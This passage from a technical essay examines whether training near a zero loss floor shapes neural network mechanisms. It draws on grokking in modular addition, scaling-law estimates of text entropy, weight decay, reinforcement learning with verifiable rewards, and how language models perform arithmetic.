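All runs should share the same training pairs and initial weights. Each noise level needs runs with and without weight decay, because weight decay dominates when the loss is near zero but may hardly matter when the data determine the scores.

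Resampling changes the floor and adds gradient noise. *Label smoothing* can separate these effects because it changes the floor without adding the noise from resampling. It keeps the labels fixed but trains the network to give the correct answer a probability below 1 and share the rest among all the answers. With matching percentages, its loss is exactly the average of the loss under resampling, so the floor and the best scores are the same. If smoothed and resampled labels led to the same computation, the noise would be irrelevant.

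Suppose a training set has contradictory labels, so that each pair appears seven times with the right answer and three times with one particular wrong answer. The lowest possible average loss is 0.61 nats, but a network reaches this floor only by memorizing the wrong answer for every pair, which again gives memorization an advantage over the rule. The closest existing case is the network that Liu and Lu forced to treat 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 alike, but they didn't identify the computation it used. To isolate the effect of the floor, an experiment would have to spread the wrong labels evenly over the possible wrong answers.

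Even in a careful design, replacing 35% of the labels also weakens the average gradient at the start of training by 35%, so a network could look less developed because it learns more slowly. Adam's rescaling should reduce this problem, and comparing networks at the same distance from their floors, as well as at the same step, would help reveal it. The clean runs without weight decay also need protection against the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues described, which finite scores largely avoid. Researchers should measure progress against the true answers because the loss on noisy labels is mostly entropy.

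Finding the trigonometric computation at every loss floor would favour the weak form, while finding it only near zero loss would favour the strong form. To isolate the role of late training, one could train with 35% label noise until the loss levels off, then switch half the runs to clean labels. Both halves would have the same early training, so it could not explain any difference that developed between them.

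## Evidence from language models trained on text

Researchers can choose the noise rate in modular addition, but they can't choose the entropy of English and don't know its exact value. They estimate the loss floor for text by training many language models of different sizes and extrapolating from their losses.

### Extrapolating to the floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their final losses with the formula

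$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). As models and datasets grow, both fractions shrink towards zero and only the constant $E$ remains. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 nats per token and wrote that it should correspond to the "entropy of natural text".

Such an estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last and all trained on ample data, have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36 nats. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.24, or 60% as much. If every further increase gains 60% as much as the last, the remaining gains add up to 0.36 and the floor is 2.00. If the third loss had been 2.38 instead, the ratio would be 55% and the floor 2.11, so an error of 0.02 in one measurement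 changes the estimated floor by more than five times as much.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, revised the 1.69 estimate to 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03. They reconstructed 240 of the original runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure and repeated the fit. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the program stop before it reached the best fit.

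The two fits also give different estimates of how far a given model is from the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss is 0.23 nats above the floor according to their formula and 0.16 nats above it according to the revised formula. Even the smaller gap is more than half a million times the test loss of the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. If late training means training close to the floor, it had hardly begun when Chinchilla's training ended.

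The most recent estimate comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which measured the losses of 77 public models on web pages from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the models' training data. It used a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The tokens of Pythia, one of the model families, averaged about 4.7 bytes on this text, so the range corresponds to 1.2 to 1.6 nats per token. This range isn't directly comparable with the 1.82 nats of Besiroglu and colleagues, because both the text and the tokens differ.

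Their calibration results imply that the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, had a loss of about 0.49 nats per byte. That is well above the whole range, though the model is from 2023 and its age may explain some of the gap.

### Why the fitted constant is not the entropy of text

The estimated loss floor can depend more on the choice of formula than on the data. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gave a floor of 0.2193, with an average error of 1.03%. The more flexible Farseer law gave a floor of about 0.0000008, with an average error of 0.82%.

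Farseer also predicted three larger runs better, so Luo and colleagues have good reason to prefer it within that range. But its near-zero floor depends on extrapolating the formula far outside the range. With unlimited data, the formula still gives a loss of about 0.18 for a model with 3.8 billion weights, the largest size they considered for the fit, and the loss drops to about 0.014 only at a trillion weights.

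Luo and colleagues also defend the low floor by arguing that long passages are almost always unique in a training set. Uniqueness brings the empirical floor close to zero, but the population floor applies here because they fitted the formulas to losses on code separate from the training set.

| Fit | Text | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Mostly web pages and books | 1.69 nats per token |
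| Besiroglu and colleagues | Same runs, partly reconstructed | 1.82 nats per token |
| Luo and colleagues, first formula | Code | 0.2193 |
| Luo and colleagues, Farseer | Same code runs | 0.0000008 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from August 2026 | 0.317 nats per byte (0.260–0.334) |

Even a single formula can fit the same data in very different ways. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative fits to four published sets of training runs that were at least as good as the fit the usual procedure returns. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set, the alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the predicted computation needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread came from poor optimization, but on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still differed by a factor of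 about 75.

The constant and the exponents can compensate for each other. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) left the constant out of a fit to six Pythia models, the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two. Assuming that model size and data contribute separately also causes errors. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) replaced the sum of the two fractions with a power of that sum and kept a constant floor. On their own set of runs, this reduced the average error for much larger models and datasets from 5.17% to 0.70%. If the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is off by several per cent at large scales, there is little reason to trust its value at infinite scale.

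A more basic problem is that the fitted constant apparently can depend on the model, whereas the entropy of text, for a given length of context, does not. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher constant for diffusion models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of predicting one word after another. If the text is comparable, the extra loss must come from the model or its training objective.

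A model's measured loss on new text gives a safer result, because the true entropy cannot be higher. Cagnetta and colleagues use model losses as upper bounds on the entropy at each context length. Scaling laws can't provide an equally firm lower bound. The argument that the loss on text has a positive floor therefore rests mainly on writers having real choices, and less on any particular value of $E$.

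### Uncertainty differs from token to token

Some tokens are easy to predict even when the average loss is about 2 nats. The word after "the United States of" is almost certain, while many words could start a new sentence.

Researchers often measure this variation by the entropy of the model's own predictions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured this entropy in the step-by-step reasoning traces that a model writes before answering competition mathematics problems. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. With two possible continuations, an entropy of 0.01 nats means the rarer one has a probability of about 0.13%. Only 20% of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats, roughly that of a 60/40 choice.

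These figures describe the model's uncertainty about text that it wrote itself. A model that is confidently wrong also has low entropy, and earlier post-training (any training after the initial *pre-training* on text) may have made the model more confident. The high share of nearly certain tokens therefore doesn't carry over directly to human writing.

Measuring entropy on human text would solve only part of the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show why with *calibrated* models, whose predicted probabilities match how often each word follows. The average entropy of such a model's predictions equals its average loss, so it includes both the entropy of the text and whatever the model has failed to learn. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall word frequencies can be perfectly calibrated, but its entropy is far higher than that of the text.

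Still, a language model with an average loss of 2 nats can have almost zero loss on a large share of its tokens, which limits what one can infer from the average. The earlier theory for datasets with both certain and conflicting labels suggests that the scores for the nearly certain tokens can keep growing while the others settle at finite values. If late training does shape mechanisms, it could therefore shape those for spelling, grammar or arithmetic even in a model whose average loss never comes near zero.

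In post-training with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, uncertain tokens seem to matter most. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Performance did not fall, and sometimes improved. These tokens often determine which line of reasoning comes next, so changing them can change the whole answer. The experiment doesn't show that the other 80% are unimportant in pre-training, where the model first has to learn to predict them.

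### Weight decay in a single pass

Weight decay plays a different main role in ordinary language model pre-training than in grokking experiments. D'Angelo and colleagues found that when models see their text roughly once, weight decay lowers the *training* loss. One would expect a penalty that worked by preventing memorization to raise the training loss and lower the loss on new text. They attribute the benefit to the balance between fast progress and noise in the updates. They also found that weight decay prevents sudden failures in training with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

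A simplified calculation shows how shrinking the weights can affect the speed of learning. Suppose each optimizer step moves the weights $w$ by a fixed length $s$ in a direction perpendicular to them. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ with learning rate $\eta$ then shrinks them by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$. For small steps, the squared norm changes by about

$$s^2-2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

so it stops changing at $\|w\|^2=s^2/(2\eta\lambda)$. From then on, each step turns the weight vector by about $s/\|w\|=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, that is about 0.8 degrees per step, and four times as much weight decay doubles it. Without weight decay the norm keeps growing, so the same step turns the weights less and less.

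Many layers in a transformer normalize their inputs, so the output depends on the direction of some weights but depends little on their overall size. For these weights, weight decay mostly controls the learning rate.

A model making a single pass over text keeps receiving large gradients from new examples, whereas a network that has already fitted its addition table does not. Weight decay also affects how strongly the model responds to those gradients. So a language model trained with weight decay is not necessarily under the same pressure to replace memorized answers with a rule.

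The term "single pass" is an approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a setting with more text than training uses, but Chinchilla's training went through its main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times on average. Passages that appear on many websites recur even more often.

### Repeated text

Once a model is trained on the same text many times, memorizing it becomes worthwhile and the empirical floor matters. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by limiting the data to 200 million tokens without limiting computation. With the usual settings, more passes and larger models helped at first but eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was 30 times the standard value, or about 3 if the standard is 0.1, a common choice for language models. Many grokking experiments use a weaker weight decay of 1.

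The earlier theory of memorization cost would predict this. But the evidence concerns the loss on new text, and Kim and colleagues' result doesn't show whether weight decay replaced one internal computation with another or just suppressed the stored passages. Strong weight decay also changes the effective learning rate, as it does in single-pass training.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models also helped. Combined with repetition, larger models and tuned weight decay, averaging reached the same loss as the baseline with 5.17 times less data. Kim and colleagues then trained a single model, eight times smaller, to imitate the group, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. A single network could evidently achieve much of the group's improvement, though ordinary training on the same text hadn't produced one that did.

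Averaging seems to be less useful in more ordinary pre-training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared groups of models with single larger models of the same total size or training compute. The larger model usually performed better, although the difference shrank with scale. The two results are consistent if models can fit repeated text in more ways, but the studies differ in many other respects.

### How much of the outcome is settled early

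Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also ran an experiment directly relevant to the influence of late training. They trained small models on text one byte at a time, using 200 bytes per weight. Some pairs were independent from the start, while others shared the first part of training and then continued separately, with the remaining text in a different order.

They measured how much the final models disagreed by the *spread*, which is the average loss of the models minus the loss of their combined prediction. If all the models predict the same thing, the spread is zero. When pairs shared the first $b$ bytes per weight of a total budget $T$, the share of the spread that disappeared was about

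$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Sharing only the first 0.5% of training removed about 8% of the disagreement in this fit, and sharing the first half removed 63%. The second half of training alone thus produced little more than a third of the spread between independent models. (The formula can't hold all the way to the end, because it would leave 14% of the spread between two copies with no separate training at all.)

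This suggests that early training has a lasting influence on how a language model resolves questions that the data leave open, at least in its predictions. It gives some support to the weak form of the claim about late training, but not strong support, because the models were far from their floor throughout and, as the experiments with artificial grammars showed, two models can make the same predictions with different internal computations. Pre-training also usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, which gives late branches less opportunity to diverge.

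### Reported grokking in pre-training

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) claims to have found grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, by studying versions of the model saved during pre-training. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

The study treats training passages as memorized once the model's loss on them has fallen and levelled off. Performance on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge kept improving after that point. Meanwhile, the model's choice of experts became more similar across passages and more consistent from layer to layer. The researchers interpret this as a transition from memorizing individual passages to using shared computations, and propose using measures of these routing changes to monitor generalization without a test set.

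The main weakness is the definition of memorization. In modular addition, a network that fits its training pairs but fails on all others must have memorized the pairs. A low loss on a passage of text doesn't show the same thing, because standard legal notices and common phrases are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on that particular copy. Showing memorization requires a comparison with similar passages outside the training set or, better, with a model trained without the passage. Since OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once, general predictability is a likely explanation for many of the low losses.

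The delay may also have a different cause from the delay in grokking. A grokking network gets no new data after it fits its training set, so its later improvement must come from a change in how it uses the same examples. OLMoE, however, kept training on new text. Its loss on one group of passages could stay flat while it learned the facts and skills needed for the tests from other text. This would look like delayed generalization even if the model had never memorized anything.

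The changes in routing are more interesting than the label "grokking" because they suggest that a model can continue to reorganize its computation while its loss on some text barely changes. Liu, Xie and colleagues also found this for the features of small models. But we can't tell from similar routing what the experts compute. A clearer test would be to stop adding new text, continue training on a fixed set and compare runs with different amounts of weight decay.

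### Improvement after the training reward saturates

Post-training can come closer to the toy tasks because many math problems have a single answer that a program can check. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several solutions to a problem, the program checks the final answers, and the update makes solutions with correct final answers more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) took this to an extreme and trained on a single problem. The problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the base model could already do most of the steps. Training on it raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same result. (The answer comes to 12.7, but the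 dataset has 12.8, so even this training label was slightly wrong.)

Accuracy on the training problem neared 100% within the first 100 steps. Accuracy on other problems kept rising long afterwards, a pattern the researchers call *post-saturation generalization*.

The paper distinguishes this improvement from grokking because regularization did not cause it. The part of the objective that rewards successful solutions produced most of the improvement on its own, while weight decay made little difference. Adding a term that rewards varied output improved the results further. The weight decay result rules out the usual explanation of grokking here, but it isn't enough to separate the two phenomena, since some networks grok modular arithmetic without weight decay.

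A better reason for the distinction is the training signal available to the model, which can remain even when training accuracy is near 100%. Here, the model learns from differences in reward within a group of solutions to the same problem. If it succeeds 99% of the time and writes eight solutions per group, about 8% of the groups still contain a failure and produce an update. If all eight succeed, the rewards are equal and that part of the gradient is exactly zero.

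The checked answer also determines very little of the text. Thousands of different solutions can end in the same number, so a model can get the maximum reward while the entropy of its output stays high. The term in the training objective that encourages varied output keeps the model trying new solutions. In modular addition, the answer is the entire output, so a network that gives the correct answer a probability of almost 1 has little left to vary.

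The starting point also matters. A network that groks usually begins with random weights and fails on new examples for a long time. The model here had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and its training and test accuracy rose together at first. Rewarding varied output alone, without checking any answers, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 percentage points. So much of the gain probably came from making better use of existing abilities, such as finishing a solution in the expected format, rather than from forming a new mechanism.

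### Arithmetic inside language models

Arithmetic is the closest thing in ordinary text to the deterministic tasks in the earlier sections. After "43 + 12 =", the next number is nearly always 55. If clean labels were the main reason small networks use trigonometric computation, we might expect language models to add in a similar way, even though the next token is uncertain in most of their training text.

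Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that it does appear to some extent. They studied three language models and showed that a *helix* describes the internal representation of a number $a$ well. The helix combines

$$a,\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10\text{ and }100.$$

That makes nine coordinates, one for the size of the number and two for each of the four periods. The periods 2, 5 and 10 carry information about the number's last digit, and the period of 100 and the linear part give its approximate value.

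Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models build a helix for $a+b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$. To test this, they replaced the activity of selected layers and measured the effect on the answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, layers 14 to 18 mainly built the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine helix coordinates fitted the model's internal state better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, where they traced the individual steps less completely.

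*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, reaches a different conclusion. They identified the neurons that most influence arithmetic answers and sorted them by the inputs that activate them. Some respond when one of the numbers lies in a certain range, and others when the result follows a certain pattern of digits. For example, one neuron in layer 30 responds to results around 5 and raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". None of these neurons can add by itself, but many together can make the right answer score highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics* and found that it accounts for most of the accuracy of the models they studied.

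The two descriptions are partly compatible. For 67 + 28, a neuron that detects results ending in 5 and another that detects results between 90 and 99 together single out 95. In a helix, the wave with a period of 10 gives the last digit, and the linear part and the wave with a period of 100 together give the range. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe could therefore be responding to different parts of a helix. The remaining dispute is whether the model first computes a common representation of the sum, as Kantamneni and Tegmark argue, or whether the neurons recognize patterns in the inputs more or less independently.

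Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of a model from different stages of pre-training and found that heuristics were already the main source of its arithmetic accuracy early on. They did not see a tidier algorithm replace the heuristics late in pre-training. This fits the weak form of the claim, although pre-training may have ended before such a replacement could begin.

We can't tell whether the entropy of text explains the difference between the tidy waves of small networks and the looser mechanisms of language models, because too much else differs. The small networks learned modular addition with arbitrary symbols, while language models are trained on numbers in decimal notation, which probably explains the periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Language models also use the same representations of numbers for dates, prices and page references, where counting or comparing sizes may be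 more useful than adding.

Another difference is that a small network can devote all its weights to one table, while a language model must divide its capacity among many tasks and improves its average loss more by learning common words than by perfecting rare sums. The language model's extra layers also allow it to use several partial methods in parallel. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, so a large collection of web text may well contain most of the sums. It is hard to measure how much of the model's accuracy comes from memorization without a set of sums it has never seen.

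The high loss of language models is an average over all text, and their loss on sums alone may be close to zero, so even the high loss doesn't cleanly distinguish them from models trained on noise-free labels. Isolating the effect of label entropy would require training two otherwise identical language models from scratch, one on text with correct sums and the other on text where some answers are replaced at random each time a sum appears, and then comparing how they add.
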